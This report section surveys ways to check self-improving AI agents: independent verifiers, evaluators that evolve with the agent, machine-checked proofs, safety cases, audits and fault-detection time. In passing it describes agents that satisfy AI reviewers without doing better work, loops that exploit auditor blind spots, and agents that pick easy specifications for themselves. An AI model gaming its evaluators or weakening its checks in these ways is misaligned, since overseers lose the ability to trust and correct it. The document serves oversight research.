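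Other studies support separating the builder from the tester. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) planted 46 faults in software services and compared the coding agent's own tests with those of an independent verifier. A verifier that started in a fresh context found significantly more of the faults, although it occasionally tested for the wrong behaviour. *Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used an evolutionary search to create stronger test suites for self-rewriting agents. The project's existing tests rejected 25.3% of rewrites that changed the software's behaviour. The new tests rejected 59.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 4.0%, but still let about 40% through.

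These studies measured whether software worked as intended, not whether an agent was safe. The lesson probably applies even more strongly to safety, because an agent that misunderstands what is forbidden will write tests that forbidden behavior can pass.

### Evaluators that improve with the agent

A fixed outside test eventually becomes saturated, and it may not cover the mistakes that newer variants make. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) proposes improving the evaluator along with the agent. The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species must keep evolving because their competitors do.

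The search runs in stages. During each stage, one frozen evaluator scores the agents while the search develops candidate replacements for it. At the end of the stage, the system tests the evaluator and the candidates on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. If a candidate does best, it becomes the new evaluator, and the system deletes the scores that depended on the old one.

A few lucky answers should not be enough to replace an evaluator, so the comparison uses a cautious estimate. If an evaluator has judged *S* examples correctly and *F* incorrectly, the estimate is a low percentile of this distribution:

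Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

An evaluator with 18 correct judgments out of 20 has a 5th-percentile estimate of about 0.73. One with 85 out of 100 ranks higher, at about 0.78, because its slightly lower success rate is based on more judgments.

An agent developed alongside a code reviewer solved 82.1% of held-out tasks on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, compared with 75.0% for one developed with a fixed evaluator. The method also improved an agent that writes scientific papers. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of its papers, compared with 21.8% for an agent from a search with a fixed reviewer. The two searches cost about the same.

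The second result depends heavily on the reviewers. The four AI reviewers accepted 2%, 43%, 81% and 29% of the same agent's papers. One reviewer came from the new system itself, and no human reviewed the papers. The higher acceptance rate shows that the agent became better at satisfying several AI reviewers, but not necessarily that it wrote better science.

Fixed evaluators can also favour work by AI. One reviewer accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates. Its accuracy on papers with known decisions was 80%, lower than that of the more lenient reviewer. A self-improvement loop could apply the same idea to safety by testing each new evaluator on unsafe variants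 that an earlier one had approved.

For safety, the anchor might be a set of actions that people have labelled safe or unsafe. An evaluator could then get better at recognising those cases, but the labels would have to cover the dangers that matter. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor limits the evaluation to what the known answers can measure. They want to add other objectives while keeping the anchor as a guardrail.

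The agents and evaluators in this system are also not very independent. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of accepted changes affected code that both the coder and the reviewer used. Sharing code makes the search efficient because one improvement can help both, but one faulty change could also make the coder worse and the reviewer less likely to notice. The anchor and the rule for replacing evaluators therefore need to stay outside the agents' control.

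### Machine-checked proofs of software

Another approach is to prove that a change preserves a particular property. The proof is a chain of logical steps that a small program, called a proof checker, can verify. Martin Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that it does not matter if an AI system invents a false proof, because the checker will reject it. This makes the method attractive for self-improving agents, since nobody has to trust the system that produced the proof.

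Machine-checked proofs about software were rare until recently because they took so much work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose verification took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

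The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these into mathematical statements covering every permitted input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 starting points in the libraries and inputs smaller than 64 MB. They show that the compiled program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

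The work also uncovered bugs that years of testing had missed. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of data and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude fixed bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs.

A self-improvement loop could require a proof whenever a variant changes a critical part of its software, such as the code that checks permissions or records the agent's actions. The loop would reject any such variant that lacked a proof, whatever its benchmark score. A proof would be much stronger than a test on a sample of inputs, provided it covers the right property.

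The easiest way to get a proof that is valid but of little use is to choose the wrong property to prove. A program that deletes a user's files and then finishes normally could satisfy the no-crash statement. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that someone must specify how an application should behave before an AI system can prove that it does, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong. An agent allowed to write its own specification could choose one that is easy to satisfy.

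An experiment by Anthropic illustrates how much the specification matters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by reasoning in ordinary language about whether the code was correct. It found 8 when it had to work out the intended rules from the code, and all 21 when researchers told it which rule to check. The experiment didn't use machine-checked proofs, but those also need someone to identify the rule.

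The checker and the model of the computer could also be wrong. Errors in the checker are easier to guard against. An operator could use several independent checkers, as mathematicians did when they examined an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of those checkers came with proofs that they could not accept an incorrect proof. The model of the computer is harder to check because it must match a physical machine. Anthropic's proofs assume a modelled RISC-V processor and Linux environment, and they cover only programs that run one thread at a time.

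### Why these proofs fall short of a Gödel machine

A Gödel machine requires a proof that a change raises total expected utility, including the effects of everything that follows from the change. The library proofs show that a program does not crash. Even thousands of them would not amount to the proof a Gödel machine requires, because they do not show whether the program does what people want.

The proofs also concern ordinary code, whose behaviour follows from exact rules. An agent's decisions come largely from a language model, and nobody has formally specified harmless behaviour in a way that a proof could use. Software around the model could guarantee that the agent never sends data to a particular address, but not that it gives honest advice.

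A proof also applies only to the version and assumptions it covers. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a constraint verified for one version may fail after a revision, so each new version needs its own evidence. A constraint can also fail because the outside world changes. For example, delegated permissions made programs unsafe if they relied on stored permissions.

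The limited proofs are still much more practical, because a developer can prove that a small permission checker enforces a written rule without first defining everything that matters to people. The self-improvement loop would then have to leave the checker and its specification unchanged, or get outside approval before changing either.

### Safety cases and outside audits

Since no single test or proof covers everything, a developer can combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The nuclear and railway industries use safety cases. For a coding agent, the developer might argue that the agent cannot damage the host computer, citing tests of the sandbox. The developer might also explain how the operator would notice unauthorised actions and stop the agent.

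In a self-improvement loop, the operator would keep a change only if the safety case still held. A better file viewer might require little new evidence, whereas a tool with internet access would require the operator to reconsider the case. Reviewers can see which claim in the case has lost its support, which they cannot see from a total score. But the people who write a safety case usually want to use the system, and they may present weak evidence persuasively or leave out an awkward possibility. A loop that produces a new version every few hours would also leave little time to examine a long argument.

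Alignment auditors look for bad behaviour more directly, by questioning a model, placing it in difficult situations and examining what it does. Petri automates part of this, and its changing scenarios are harder to memorise than a fixed benchmark. In the study of automated researchers, however, the same model acted as auditor and judge, so one blind spot could affect both the choice of scenarios and the scores. A loop that selected variants by their audit results could exploit such a blind spot repeatedly. Auditors also use the reasoning that models write out, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that this reasoning is becoming a weaker indicator.

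An outside auditor also needs to know whether the system it tested is the one being served. A developer might have one version audited and serve another, perhaps because an improvement loop replaced the first in the meantime. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that can prove which model produced an answer. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing the proof takes about 72 times as much computation per processor as ordinary use, so spot checks are more realistic than a proof for every answer. The proof identifies the model but does not show that it is safe, and a separate check would have to cover the agent's harness.

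### How long people take to notice a fault

Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, suggests in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that a better measure of human oversight is how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it could be. He worries that engineers will become "rubber stamps" if AI agents produce code faster than people can check it.

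The right detection time depends on the speed of the loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine averaged about one iteration every 4.2 hours. If an engineer took three days to notice a fault, the loop would have run about 17 more iterations, some of which might have built on the faulty version. An operator could use detection time to limit the pace, for example by requiring the loop to pause before it produces more changes than people can review.

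The operator could measure detection time by planting harmless faults in proposed changes without telling reviewers which changes contain them. The average detection time would be misleading on its own because it leaves out faults that nobody finds. If reviewers find five of ten faults after one hour and never find the rest, the average is one hour even though they missed half the faults. The operator should therefore report both the share of faults that reviewers miss and the time they take to find the others.

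Planted faults can also be easier to recognise than real ones, especially if reviewers learn what the tests usually look like. Pressure to respond quickly could lead reviewers to flag obvious mistakes and spend less time on subtle ones. Cao proposes this measure without evidence that faster detection makes systems safer. It would at least show when a loop is changing the system faster than reviewers can check it, which a rising benchmark score cannot show. Quick detection protects users only if the reviewers also have the authority to stop the loop and a safe earlier version to restore.
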